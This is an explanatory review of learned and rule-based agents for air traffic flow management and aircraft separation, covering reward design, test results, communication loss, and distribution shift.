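Suppose a system predicts that a storm will clear by five o'clock and recommends releasing 10 flights into a sector that can normally hold 10. If the storm stays, the sector may have room for only 7, but the flights will already be in the air. Controllers then have to turn some away or put them in holding patterns while other aircraft are also avoiding the storm. This makes controllers more likely to notice a conflict late, or to solve one conflict by creating another. If aircraft come too close, collision avoidance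 is the only remaining safeguard.

Predicting a storm that never comes usually just wastes capacity, because flights wait on the ground unnecessarily. A designer can therefore make a system safer by keeping some capacity spare when the forecast is uncertain, although this increases delays.

A system can also fail because its objective is wrong, even when its forecast is right. Baneshi and colleagues' policy that only avoided hotspots, for example, made the traffic harder to manage. A system designed only to save flying time could send many aircraft through the same gap between storms. Each reroute might look sensible to the manager who approves it, even if the reroutes together overload the next sector.

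Human review can catch some of these errors, but a manager who sees the same wrong forecast as the software has little reason to reject its advice. Review also takes time and staff, and WWNO reports that the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short and that many controllers have to work overtime. To find out whether SMART makes their work safer, the FAA would have to measure how often sectors exceed their capacity with and without it, as well as how much time and fuel it saves.

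## Can learned agents keep aircraft safely apart?

Flow management limits how many aircraft enter a sector, but someone still has to keep them apart. Researchers have trained agents to do this in simulation, and the agents succeed nearly every time on simple routes. What these success rates imply about safety depends on what each study counts as a failure and how much traffic it simulates.

### A policy that only changes speed

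In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019), every aircraft is an agent. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft slows to its minimum cruise speed, holds its current speed or accelerates to its maximum. It cannot turn, climb or descend.

The study used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. BlueSky is convenient for training because it includes the speed range of each aircraft type and lets a Python program read the traffic data and send back instructions. All the simulated aircraft were Boeing 747-400s.

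Keeping aircraft apart by changing only their speed requires acting early. Suppose two aircraft flying at 480 knots would reach a merging point at the same moment, and one slows to 450 knots. It falls behind by half a nautical mile a minute, so it takes six minutes to open a gap of 3 nautical miles. The other aircraft flies 48 nautical miles in that time.

Each aircraft runs a copy of the same neural network. The network receives the aircraft's own speed, acceleration, route and distances to the intersection and the end of the route, along with similar data on the three nearest aircraft. The input excludes aircraft that have already passed the intersection or whose routes don't cross the aircraft's own, which Brittain and Wei found was critical for learning.

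The reward depends only on d, the distance in nautical miles to the nearest aircraft:

- −1 if d is below 3
- −0.1 + 0.005d if d is at least 3 but below 10
- 0 if d is 10 or more

| Distance to nearest aircraft | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nautical miles | −1 |
| 2.9 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.085 |
| 5 | −0.075 |
| 9 | −0.055 |
| 10 | 0 |

Brittain and Wei use "conflict" for any distance below 3 miles, which most of the field calls a loss of separation. The penalty for one step below 3 miles is about the same as for 12 steps, or nearly two and a half minutes, just outside that distance. But the penalty is no larger at 0.1 miles than at 2.9, so a near-collision is penalised no more than a minor infringement. The reward also doesn't include a penalty for delay or fuel use, so a policy could delay every aircraft without lowering its reward.

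Only aircraft that are too close to another receive the penalty, so the reward is local. This makes the design cooperative in a looser sense than Amato's definition, which requires one shared reward. The cooperation comes from the shared network, which training adjusts to improve the aircraft's combined results.

### What the 99.97% measured

Brittain and Wei tested the design in two sectors, one where three routes crossed at two intersections and one where two routes merged. Thirty aircraft entered in each run, at intervals of four, five or six minutes. After 20,000 training runs in the first sector and 5,000 in the second, they tested each policy 200 times. On average, 29.99 of the 30 aircraft left the first sector without coming within 3 miles of another, and all 30 did so in the second.

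They describe this as resolving 99.97% and 100% of conflicts. But 99.97% is the share of aircraft that had no loss of separation (an average of 29.99 out of 30), and some of those aircraft might never have come close to another. The published average and standard deviation are consistent with a single loss of separation across all 200 runs, involving 2 of the 6,000 aircraft.

This was an impressive result for an early study, but Brittain and Wei did not compare their policy with existing software such as NASA's Autoresolver, which computes possible flight paths one at a time until it finds one without a conflict. They suspected that some arrangements of aircraft make 3-mile separation impossible, and proposed alerting a human controller in such cases.

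### Keeping track of more neighbours

An aircraft 20 miles away can matter more than one 5 miles away if it will reach an intersection at the same time as your aircraft. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) compared a network that saw the five nearest aircraft with two types of network that can take in any number of aircraft.

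A recurrent network processes the data on neighbouring aircraft one at a time, usually from the farthest to the nearest, and keeps a running summary. The aircraft it processes last tend to influence the summary most, so the designer has to choose a good order.

An attention network needs no order. It gives each neighbour a score, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the neighbours' data according to those weights:

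weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

If three neighbours score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts how the scores are computed, so the network can learn to give a distant aircraft the most weight when that aircraft matters most.

The researchers tested the networks in three sectors with different layouts. On each route, a new aircraft entered every three to six minutes. At 480 knots, that puts aircraft on the same route 24 to 48 miles apart, so most of the difficulty was at the crossings. These were the average numbers of aircraft, out of 30, that got through without a loss of separation:

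| Method | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.77 | 29.88 | 29.46 |
| Recurrent, farthest first | 29.95 | 29.61 | 29.57 |
| Five nearest | 29.88 | 29.93 | 28.76 |
| Random speed changes | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |

The attention network's main advantage was faster training. In sector A, it took 16,665 training runs to first reach a perfect average over 150 runs, while the five-nearest network took 35,459 and the recurrent network 80,398. Its final policy was not the best in any sector, and in sector C about one in 56 aircraft lost separation.

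In sector A, 59% of aircraft got through safely even though they changed speed at random, so a learned policy's success rate should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero.

Brittain and colleagues also ran the attention policy with 10 to 100 aircraft, without retraining it, and about the same share got through. But aircraft still entered at the same rate, so runs with more aircraft lasted longer without making the sector more crowded.

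### A test with European schedules

In 2021, Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *A Deep Ensemble Method for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICAPS conference on automated planning. They used a simulator developed by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and one day's schedule for 1,668 aircraft in southern Europe. They created 30 test days by shifting departures by up to half an hour.

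Ghosh and colleagues argued that avoiding conflicts without considering congestion and delay leads to unrealistic solutions. Their agents therefore lost 1,000 points for coming within 10 kilometres of another aircraft, 100 for being in a congested area and 1 for every kilometre behind schedule. They also lost points for flying at inefficient speeds.

The ensemble combines two learned policies. One compares an aircraft's situation with 1,000 representative situations and works best in familiar traffic. The other is a neural network that takes in more of the surrounding traffic. It should cope better with unfamiliar situations but can be erratic. A second neural network learns which policy to follow for each aircraft at each step. Every aircraft runs copies of the same networks, so the design is still multiagent.

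The researchers also retrained Brittain and Wei's 2019 design with the new reward and actions. Another rival, local search, needs no training. Each aircraft simply picks the speed that is best for the total reward at that moment, assuming that the others don't change theirs. These were the improvements in reward over flying the original schedule:

| Method | Low fuel penalty | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
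| 2019 design | 10.3% | 6.2% | Close to 0% |
| Local search | 10.1% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Ensemble | 18.8% | 12.1% | 3.6% |

The ensemble clearly beat the 2019 design, but local search beat the ensemble when fuel was expensive. Local search also beat the 2019 design at two of the three fuel settings, which suggests that researchers should compare learned policies with simple methods more often.

These percentages are weak evidence about separation because they combine safety with punctuality and fuel. The agents also act only every four minutes, and the reward uses the distances between aircraft at those moments. Two aircraft that cross at right angles at 480 knots spend less than a minute within 10 kilometres of each other, so a check every four minutes would miss at least three in four such encounters.

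### Training for airspace the agents have not seen

A policy trained in one sector may fail in another. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (January 2026) tried to solve this by varying the training. They studied small, slow aircraft that can hover, such as air taxis.

The training sector was a circle with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. Two routes crossed it at an angle that changed from run to run, and they carried between 1 and 20 aircraft with different preferred speeds. Once a second, each aircraft could hold its speed or change it by 5 knots. The researchers trained each policy on about 75 days of traffic in the BlueSky simulator.

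The reward is more detailed than the one from 2019:

- If no conflict is coming, an aircraft earns points for flying close to its preferred speed.
- If its current path leads to a loss of separation within a set time, it receives a penalty that grows as that moment approaches.
- If another aircraft is within 5 miles, it receives a further penalty, which is four times as large at 1 mile as at 4.
- If another aircraft is within 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision, it loses 100 points and the simulator removes it.

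"Conflict" has its usual meaning here, a predicted loss of separation.

The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It represents each neighbouring aircraft as a token, much as a language model represents a word, and adds a token for the aircraft it controls. The network compares all the tokens and uses the controlled aircraft's token to choose its speed. It can handle any number of neighbours, including none.

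Aziz and Wei tested the policies in three new airspaces. In one, three routes merged, and in another, the merged route went on to a four-way intersection. The third stood in for unstructured airspace, with up to ten aircraft on random routes. The baseline was an attention network from Brittain and Wei's later work. Each type of network was trained three times, and each trained copy flew 1,000 test runs:

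| Airspace | Network | Near mid-air collisions per 1,000 runs | Loss of separation per run | Time near preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Attention | 5 | 225 s | 62% |
| Merge | Transformer | 1 | 30 s | 71% |
| Merge and intersection | Attention | 10 | 556 s | 56% |
| Merge and intersection | Transformer | 0 | 97 s | 65% |
| Unstructured | Attention | 12 | 1,486 s | 53% |
| Unstructured | Transformer | 3 | 1,569 s | 69% |

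The standard deviations suggest that the study counted each near mid-air collision twice, once per aircraft. If so, the transformer had six in 9,000 runs and the baseline had 40.

The transformer was much better on fixed routes. In unstructured airspace it had fewer near mid-air collisions than the baseline but spent slightly more time in loss of separation. That time, summed over every pair of aircraft, was about 26 minutes per run, and it rose to about an hour when seven or more aircraft were present at once.

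Aziz and Wei blame the restriction to speed changes. Some of the random routes were impossible to fly safely without having every aircraft hover, so the researchers let an aircraft leave the simulation if it had lost separation and could slow to a stop. The results for unstructured airspace therefore exclude what those aircraft would have done next.

The transformer in the table has one layer. With two layers, there were even fewer near mid-air collisions, but aircraft spent longer in loss of separation in all three airspaces. With three layers, near mid-air collisions rose to 73 per 1,000 runs at the merge and intersection, perhaps because the larger network needed more training. Aziz and Wei judged one layer best overall, but a designer who cared most about near mid-air collisions would have chosen two.

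### Project Bluebird's learned agent

Project Bluebird develops agents for UK airspace. It is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, a British air traffic control company. The agents run in BluebirdDT, a detailed simulation, or "digital twin", of that airspace.

One problem with learned policies is that they give too many instructions. A controller says "turn right 70 degrees" once over the radio, while a policy that works in small steps might give seven instructions for the same turn. A designer could let the policy choose from all the instructions controllers use, but there are more than 100 for each aircraft, which makes learning harder.

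*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) kept the small steps for training and combined them afterwards. Its policy controls two aircraft with only five actions: turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

During training, every instruction brings a penalty that starts at 1 point and fades to zero over ten steps, or one minute. A single turn adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 penalty points, before weighting. Three turns spread over several minutes add 16.5 points, but three on consecutive steps add only 7.5. The policy learns to turn in bursts because each new turn restarts the penalty instead of adding a second one.

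After training, a program called action stacking turns each burst into one instruction:

1. It pauses the simulation and asks the policy for an action.
2. If the policy chooses a turn, the program updates the aircraft's instructed heading and asks again.
3. It keeps adding turns as long as the policy repeats the same one for the same aircraft.
4. When the policy stops or switches to the other aircraft, the program issues the total as a single instruction.

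In tests where the policy only had to guide two aircraft along their routes, it averaged 113 instructions per half-hour run without the penalty and 14.5 with it. Stacking reduced this to 7.2. The method also works for altitude, and in one example it combined 15 small climbs into one instruction.

Carvell and colleagues then trained policies to keep the two aircraft at least 5 miles apart. The policy with stacking lost separation in one of 100 runs, while a policy that chose directly from 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, lost it in nine. But the policy with stacking gave about 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, for only two aircraft. That rate is far too high for a controller with a busy sector and one radio frequency.

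### Project Bluebird's planner

Bluebird's other agent, Mallard, plans with rules and does not learn. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes with parallel lanes. The lanes are 7 miles apart and aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in adjacent lanes.

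Mallard starts with an efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates the next hour, including variations in wind, slow responses from pilots and lost radio contact. It then tries standard solutions to the earliest conflict it finds, in order of preference. For two aircraft flying head-on, it might first move them into separate lanes, then try sending one lower. After each change it simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict can cause another.

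Mallard searches up to three changes deep. With five possible solutions at each stage, it could have to simulate 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 revised plans. If none is safe, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller.

Mallard's main advantage is that people can check its reasoning, because its records show which conflict led to each instruction and which standard solution it applied. Its weakness is that it relies on its simulation, so an error in the model of an aircraft's climb could make a dangerous plan look safe.

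Kent and colleagues tested Mallard on only a few of the scenarios that Bluebird uses to assess agents with human experts, and they reported no success rates. Mallard and the action-stacking policy also did different tasks, so it is too early to say which approach is safer.

### One controller or one policy per aircraft?

Bluebird's two agents are central controllers, while the other designs give each aircraft its own copy of a shared policy:

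| Design | Who decides | Learned? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittain and Wei | Each aircraft | Yes | Speed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Each aircraft | Yes | Speed |
| Aziz and Wei | Each aircraft | Yes | Speed |
| Carvell and colleagues | One policy for two aircraft | Yes | Heading, or altitude in a separate test with one aircraft |
| Kent and colleagues | One planner for the whole sector | No | Lane, altitude and speed |

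A central controller can coordinate two aircraft by telling one to climb and the other to descend, but aircraft with separate policies may both make the same choice. If two aircraft are equally far from a crossing and both slow down to let the other pass, they will still arrive together. The 2019 design gives each aircraft information about which route it is on, so the policy could learn that one route goes first. In Aziz and Wei's design, each aircraft receives information about which side another aircraft is coming from, so it could learn a give-way rule like the one drivers use.

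A central learner is hard to scale to many aircraft. Carvell and colleagues avoid the rapid growth in joint actions by giving one small instruction at a time, so 20 aircraft would need only 41 actions. But their policy takes four numbers for each aircraft and two for each pair, so its input would grow from 10 numbers for two aircraft to 460 for 20. The network would also need a fixed limit on the number of aircraft. Running a shared policy on each aircraft avoids that limit.

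A central controller is also a single point of failure. If its computer or radio stops working, the whole sector needs a backup at once. If each aircraft instead runs its own copy of the policy on board, a broken computer directly affects only that aircraft, although the others were trained on the assumption that it behaves as they do. Any flaw in the trained network is still present in every aircraft.

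Accountability is simpler with a central agent. UK controllers already use software that predicts conflicts and lets them test an instruction before giving it. The software does not suggest instructions, and the controller is fully responsible for the decision. A central agent could start by recommending instructions within this arrangement, and one organisation would hold the records if something went wrong.

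If two aircraft with their own policies came too close, investigators would have to combine records from both. Each aircraft's actions might look reasonable on their own, and the airlines, manufacturers and the policy's developer could dispute who was at fault. Calling in a human controller for difficult cases would not fully solve this, since a controller who had not been directing the traffic would first have to work out what was happening.

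For airliners, it therefore makes more sense to start with a central agent that advises a controller. Separate policies are more attractive for large numbers of drones or air taxis, which controllers could not direct one by one.

### What success rates mean for a day's traffic

If every flight had the same risk as in Brittain and Wei's first test, where 2 of 6,000 aircraft lost separation, the 1,668 flights in the southern European schedule would produce about 100 losses of separation a year. The 40,000 flights that Tumer and Agogino cite for US airspace would produce six or seven a day. At the rate in sector C of the 2020 study, the southern European schedule would produce about 15 a day.

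These are illustrations, not forecasts. Real flights cross several sectors, so they have more chances to meet other aircraft, but many of those sectors are quieter than the simulated ones. A real system could also turn aircraft or change their altitude.

The tests are also too small to estimate the rate of bad runs precisely. One bad run in 200 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.8%. Even the perfect score at the merging point is compatible with a rate of up to 1.8%, or about one run in 55.

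Comparing success rates between studies is also risky because the tasks can differ in difficulty. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 94.1% in its densest simulated traffic. This is well below 99.97%, but the agent had a harder task, with 27 combinations of heading, speed and altitude changes. It also reduced near mid-air collisions by about 59% compared with the next-best method.

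How close the aircraft came also matters. Two aircraft 2.9 miles apart have broken a 3-mile rule but are in no immediate danger, while two aircraft 500 feet apart may have avoided a collision only by luck. Aziz and Wei's separate counts are therefore more informative than a single success rate.

The most useful comparison would be with human controllers handling the same traffic, since controllers sometimes lose separation too. Brittain and Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, and Aziz and Wei did not make that comparison, but Kent and colleagues plan to for Mallard.

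## What fails when agents see only part of the situation or lose contact?

Simulated aircraft usually receive accurate, current positions for the traffic around them. In 2020, for example, Brittain and colleagues assumed that every other aircraft's position was available, perhaps through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. Real aircraft and robots have to act on information with gaps and errors, so two agents can cause an accident even when each acts sensibly on the information it has.

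There are four main causes:

- Limited sensor range. Two robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Each sees three cells ahead, and those cells are clear, but the robots meet in the middle and block each other.
- Noisy measurements. Two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude. Each measures the other's altitude with a small random error and moves away from it. If each measures the other as slightly lower, both climb. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the aircraft will choose the same direction half the time.
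- Late messages. Two aircraft will reach a merging point together. A slows down to let B go first and reports this, but B has already slowed down to let A go first. When the reports arrive, both may speed up again.
- Lost messages. Robot A is searching the east wing of a building and B the west wing. A's battery runs low, so it asks B to take over and returns to base. B never gets the message, finishes the west wing and returns too. Nobody searches the rest of the east wing.

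Late messages are easier to handle than lost ones because the receiver can check when they were sent. A receiver can't detect that a message was lost unless it was expecting one. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall and Clarke, 2025) also treats delay and complete loss of signal as separate risks, though for a single aircraft.

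How much a gap matters depends on speed. The aircraft in the 2020 study chose a speed every 12 seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing head-on at a combined 900 knots cover 3 nautical miles. If they are 6 miles apart at one update, they will be 3 miles apart at the next, which is the minimum separation. If that update doesn't arrive, they will use up the remaining 3 miles and meet by the time the following one is due.

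### Why messages cannot make both sides certain

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals must attack a city at the same time but can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

Rescue robots could face the same problem. Suppose robots A and B have to lift a slab off a trapped person. Lifting together at noon frees the person, but if only one robot lifts, the slab tips and crushes the person. Only A can see whether the slab is ready to lift, so the robots never lift it unless at least one message has got through. The radio can lose any message without the sender noticing.

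A sends "lift at noon" but can't tell whether B received it, so B sends a confirmation. Now B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and A may not lift without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would be the one in doubt. The following proof shows that a longer exchange doesn't help:

1. Suppose the robots follow fixed rules that never let one of them lift alone, and that sometimes lead both to lift.
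2. Of all the cases in which both lift, take the one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrives, since the robots never lift without any.
3. Look at the last message that arrives. Say A sent it and B received it.
4. Now suppose the radio loses that message and all later ones. A has still received exactly the same messages as before, so it still lifts.
5. The rules never let A lift alone, so B must lift too.
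6. Both robots now lift after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts step 2. So no such rules exist.

The same argument works if B sent the last message.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the difficulty in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both robots know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can attack safely only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking. But the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge on an unreliable link, according to a related theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*. Each confirmation adds only one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

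### What unreliable messages still allow

The proof rules out a guarantee for actions that are dangerous unless both agents take part. Agents that lose contact can still do things that are safe to do alone, such as stopping a rover, and follow rules they already had. CADRE's rovers, for instance, need a link to their leader to coordinate but can refuse an unsafe task by themselves.

*Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (Almeida, 2007) describes two ways around the problem: make assumptions about how often messages get lost, or accept a weaker guarantee.

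Suppose each radio message has an independent 20% chance of being lost. A sends ten copies of "lift at noon" and then lifts regardless, while B lifts if it receives at least one copy. A lifts alone only if all ten copies are lost, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With a 60% chance of losing each message, that probability rises to about one in 165. But if a steel door blocks the signal, all ten copies will probably be lost together.

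The robots can also limit the risk without knowing the loss rate:

1. A picks a random number from 1 to 10 and includes it in its first message.
2. The robots take turns confirming each other's messages, up to 11 messages in total, and stop when one gets lost.
3. Each robot lifts only if it can tell that at least the chosen number of messages arrived.

Suppose the fifth message arrives and the sixth doesn't. The robot that received the fifth can tell that five arrived, but the other can confirm only four. They disagree only if the chosen number is 5, which has a one in ten chance. Wherever the exchange breaks off, at most one number causes a disagreement, so the risk is never more than one in ten, provided that the losses don't depend on the number. Choosing from 1 to 100 reduces the risk to 1%, which is still high when someone is lying under the slab, and the robots then need up to 101 messages.

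### Remembering and estimating what others are doing

The simplest remedy for missing information is memory, which greatly helped the learned policy in the rescue simulations by Dimša and colleagues. But a remembered position goes out of date. An aircraft flying at 450 knots can be up to 1.5 nautical miles from its last reported position after 12 seconds, and 3 miles after 24. By then, another aircraft relying on memory alone has to stay 6 miles from the reported position to be sure of 3 miles' separation, which uses more airspace.

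A belief estimate is more precise because it assigns probabilities to the things that could have happened. Suppose robot A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is stuck. B reports regularly when it is working and sends nothing when it is stuck. If the radio loses each report with probability L, and A has missed n reports in a row, the chance that B is stuck is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × Lⁿ)

| Reports missed in a row | Chance that B is stuck, 20% loss | Chance that B is stuck, 60% loss |
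|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 8% |
| 2 | 57% | 13% |
| 3 | 87% | 20% |

After three missed reports, A should probably go look for B if the radio usually works, but not if it is very unreliable. If A assumes the wrong loss rate, it may abandon its own search unnecessarily or leave B stuck.

Learned policies can form such estimates from experience. Brittain (2021), in *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance*, trained aircraft to learn how others behave without receiving messages about their intentions. This could help when competing delivery companies don't want to share their plans. However, an aircraft may misjudge others that behave differently from the traffic in training.

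Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) addressed noisy measurements in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* by adding small disturbances to the policy's input while the aircraft were flying, so that the policy would depend less on one exact reading. This was one of two additions that made separation safer in simulation, but it requires extra computing for every decision.

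### Training with dropped messages

A policy that always receives messages in training can become dependent on them. Designers can prevent this by randomly deleting messages in the simulator. With 20% loss, for example, each link's message has a 20% chance at every step of being replaced with a blank and marked as missing in the policy's input. The policy is then rewarded according to how well it acts without that message.

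Randomly deleting messages during training makes learning harder, and a policy trained with heavy losses may underuse messages when the radio works. Random deletion also produces mostly short gaps, while a robot behind a thick wall may be out of contact for minutes. With 20% loss, the chance of losing all of a given run of five messages is one in 3,125.

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) combined this training with estimates of the missing messages. Their simulated robots are divided into four fixed groups and move between shelves one cell at a time. Each group has a coordinator that always has its own robots' positions. Only messages between groups can get lost, with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%.

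At every step, each coordinator does the following:

1. It uses the messages it has received from the other groups. If one is missing, a recurrent network estimates the other robots' positions and latest moves from earlier messages.
2. One policy turns this information into a signal from a short list. A second policy uses the signal, the positions of the group's own robots and their destinations to propose a move for each robot.
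3. A safety filter checks these moves against every cell that robots from other groups could reach in one step. If it can't find a safe set of moves, the whole group waits.

In training, the simulator has a copy of every lost message, so the recurrent network can learn from the difference between its estimate and the real message.

The first baseline was IC3Net, an existing method for learned communication. In teams of 40 and 60 robots, the new method brought more robots to their destinations than IC3Net at all three loss rates. In the second baseline, each robot decided for itself and communicated with all the others. At 20% loss, this baseline learned reasonably well with 20 or 40 robots, but with 60 it earned a much lower reward than the new method. Sun and colleagues show the success rates as curves and don't state how far they fell as losses increased.

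With 20% loss, no robots collided in 100 test runs at each of five team sizes, from 40 to 100 robots. The safety filter changed 3.5% to 7.9% of moves. For any one team size, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 3.6% of runs. Sun and colleagues don't report collisions at 40% or 60% loss, where the filter has to rely on estimates more often.

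The proof that the filter prevents collisions between groups assumes the estimated positions are correct. Suppose the network estimates that a robot is at cell 5 of an aisle when it is at cell 7. The filter calculates that the robot will be at cell 4, 5 or 6 after the next step, so it may let another robot move from cell 8 to cell 7 and hit the first robot.

The study didn't test the method without the estimates, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. It also tested each policy only at the loss rate used in its training. Grouping the robots reduces communication, with 100 robots needing at most 300 position reports per step between groups, compared with 9,900 if every robot reports to every other. But the method requires that coordinators never lose contact with their own robots, which would be hard to ensure in a collapsed building.

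### Messages that the agents invent

Agents can also learn what to send. The scouts and firefighting robots in the study by Seraj and colleagues learn to exchange short strings of ones and zeros. In a search task with three robots on a 5-by-5 grid, the researchers randomly flipped some of the bits in 16-bit messages.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 decibels, the study's formula gives a bit error rate of about 2%, so about 28% of messages contain at least one error. The team performed only 4.57% worse than with a perfect link. With very heavy noise, it took nearly 20 steps to finish, about as many as a team without communication.

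The robots did much worse when the noise increased with distance. At the same signal strength, noise would flip about 15% of the bits sent between two robots four cells apart, and only about 7% of their messages would arrive intact. This is worrying for rescue teams, which have to spread out to search quickly.

These tests cover messages that arrive damaged but on time. Many real radio systems detect and discard damaged messages, so noise would lead to lost messages. Learned messages are also hard for people to check, and a robot from another manufacturer would have to learn the same code before it could join the team.

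Liu and colleagues' PILOC search agents did only a little worse without map sharing, but they still had their virtual scent marks, so a real rescue team's performance might drop more. A team that suddenly loses a link it has learned to rely on could also do worse than one that never had it.

### Aircraft that cannot see the others

*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) tested what happens when some aircraft lose communication. It simulated air taxis over New York City, with 29 landing sites and five lanes stacked 300 feet apart. Every four seconds, each aircraft could change its speed, climb, descend or carry on unchanged. A near mid-air collision was counted when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

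The main measure was the risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the policy / chance without it

If a policy reduces near mid-air collisions from 200 to 10, the risk ratio is 0.05. A ratio above 1 means the policy makes flying more dangerous. The researchers compared a new attention-network policy with an earlier one. The aircraft without a policy followed their flight plans.

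In the communication test, with a fleet of 100 aircraft, the program set at the start of each flight whether the aircraft could receive information about others. If it couldn't, it received none for the entire flight. As fewer aircraft had communication, the risk ratio rose for both policies, but it stayed much lower for the new policy, and the gap between the two grew. Brittain and colleagues show this in a graph without giving exact values.

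Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the risk rises:

| Aircraft with communication | Pairs in which both see each other | Only one sees the other | Neither sees the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

If only one aircraft can see the other, it must do all the avoiding. If neither can, the policy doesn't protect them from each other. Brittain's 2021 dissertation also describes the need for surrounding aircraft to adapt to those that lose communication.

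The 2023 test was harsh because the affected aircraft could not receive information for the whole flight, but others could still see them. A complete radio failure could be worse, because an aircraft might also stop broadcasting its position, and then nobody would know to avoid it.

### False and missing position reports

Brittain and colleagues also added random errors to the ADS-B positions. The errors had a standard deviation of 100 feet in altitude, which is the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, and 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude, or about 36 feet from north to south. Even with these errors, the new policy was safer than the earlier policy with perfect information.

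Random errors are relatively easy to handle because they tend to average out over several reports, but a constant error, such as a position that is always wrong by half a mile, does not. ADS-B broadcasts also carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker could fake an aircraft. If a policy makes a plane climb to avoid the fake aircraft, the plane may move into the path of a real one.

A missing report can be just as misleading. An attention network weighs only the neighbours in its input, so if an aircraft drops out, the network acts as if that aircraft were not there. Designers can keep the aircraft in the input with its last position and the age of the report, but the policy has to learn how cautious to be about old reports. Radar or on-board sensors can expose false positions and fill gaps, but this requires extra equipment and a way to decide which source to believe when they disagree.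 The 2023 study did not test false reports, or reports that came and went during a flight.

### Rules that need no message

Agents can avoid some joint errors by following rules they shared before losing contact. If two aircraft approach head-on and both turn right, they pass safely without communicating. Robots can keep to the right in corridors, or return to the last place where they had a signal.

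Such rules slow the robots down and don't cover every situation. A robot that turns back whenever it loses contact can't search the deepest parts of a mine. Turning back is also dangerous if only one robot notices that contact has been lost. Robot A might lose its signal and return through a narrow tunnel while robot B, which has received no warning, enters from the other end. The fallback rule has to be safe even if B is still following the original plan, so A might need to check for a robot coming the other way and wait in a side passage.

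*Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* considers uncrewed aircraft that have lost the link to their remote pilot. Air traffic controllers cannot redirect such an aircraft, so they have to move other traffic around it, which requires enough time and knowledge of its planned route. A predictable fallback route makes this easier, but interference could cut off several aircraft at once, just when controllers need room to move the rest.

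## What fails when conditions differ from those in training?

An agent can fail in a situation that its training did not include, even if its radio link is perfect. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and real ones a distribution shift. For example, the traffic may be heavier, the ground softer or the airspace laid out differently. Team-mates are part of the conditions too, so a policy can fail because another agent behaves in a new way.

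A neural network produces an action even for an input unlike anything in its training. That action is little better than a guess, but nothing about it shows this.

### Heavier traffic

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, studied this with simulated drones in a disc of airspace 6 kilometres across, divided into 16 layers, each 50 feet high. Most drones cruised straight ahead and made no attempt to avoid others. About one in 20 had to climb or descend through the layers without causing an intrusion, defined as coming within 50 metres of another drone in the same layer. The policy steering these drones received data on up to three others, and its only reward was a penalty at every time step for each intrusion.

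The researchers first trained and tested a separate policy at each traffic density. They compared it with a geometric rule that makes the smallest change in speed or direction needed to resolve a conflict. These were the intrusions per 1,000 climbs or descents:

| Drones per square nautical mile | Geometric rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
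| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

Learning performed worst relative to the rule in light traffic, where intrusions are so rare that the training data contain few examples of them.

The researchers then tested policies at traffic densities they had not been trained on. The policy trained at 25 drones per square mile did badly in heavy traffic. It made drones climb more slowly as traffic increased, which probably works when the layers are nearly empty and a drone can wait safely for a gap, but there is nowhere safe to wait in crowded layers.

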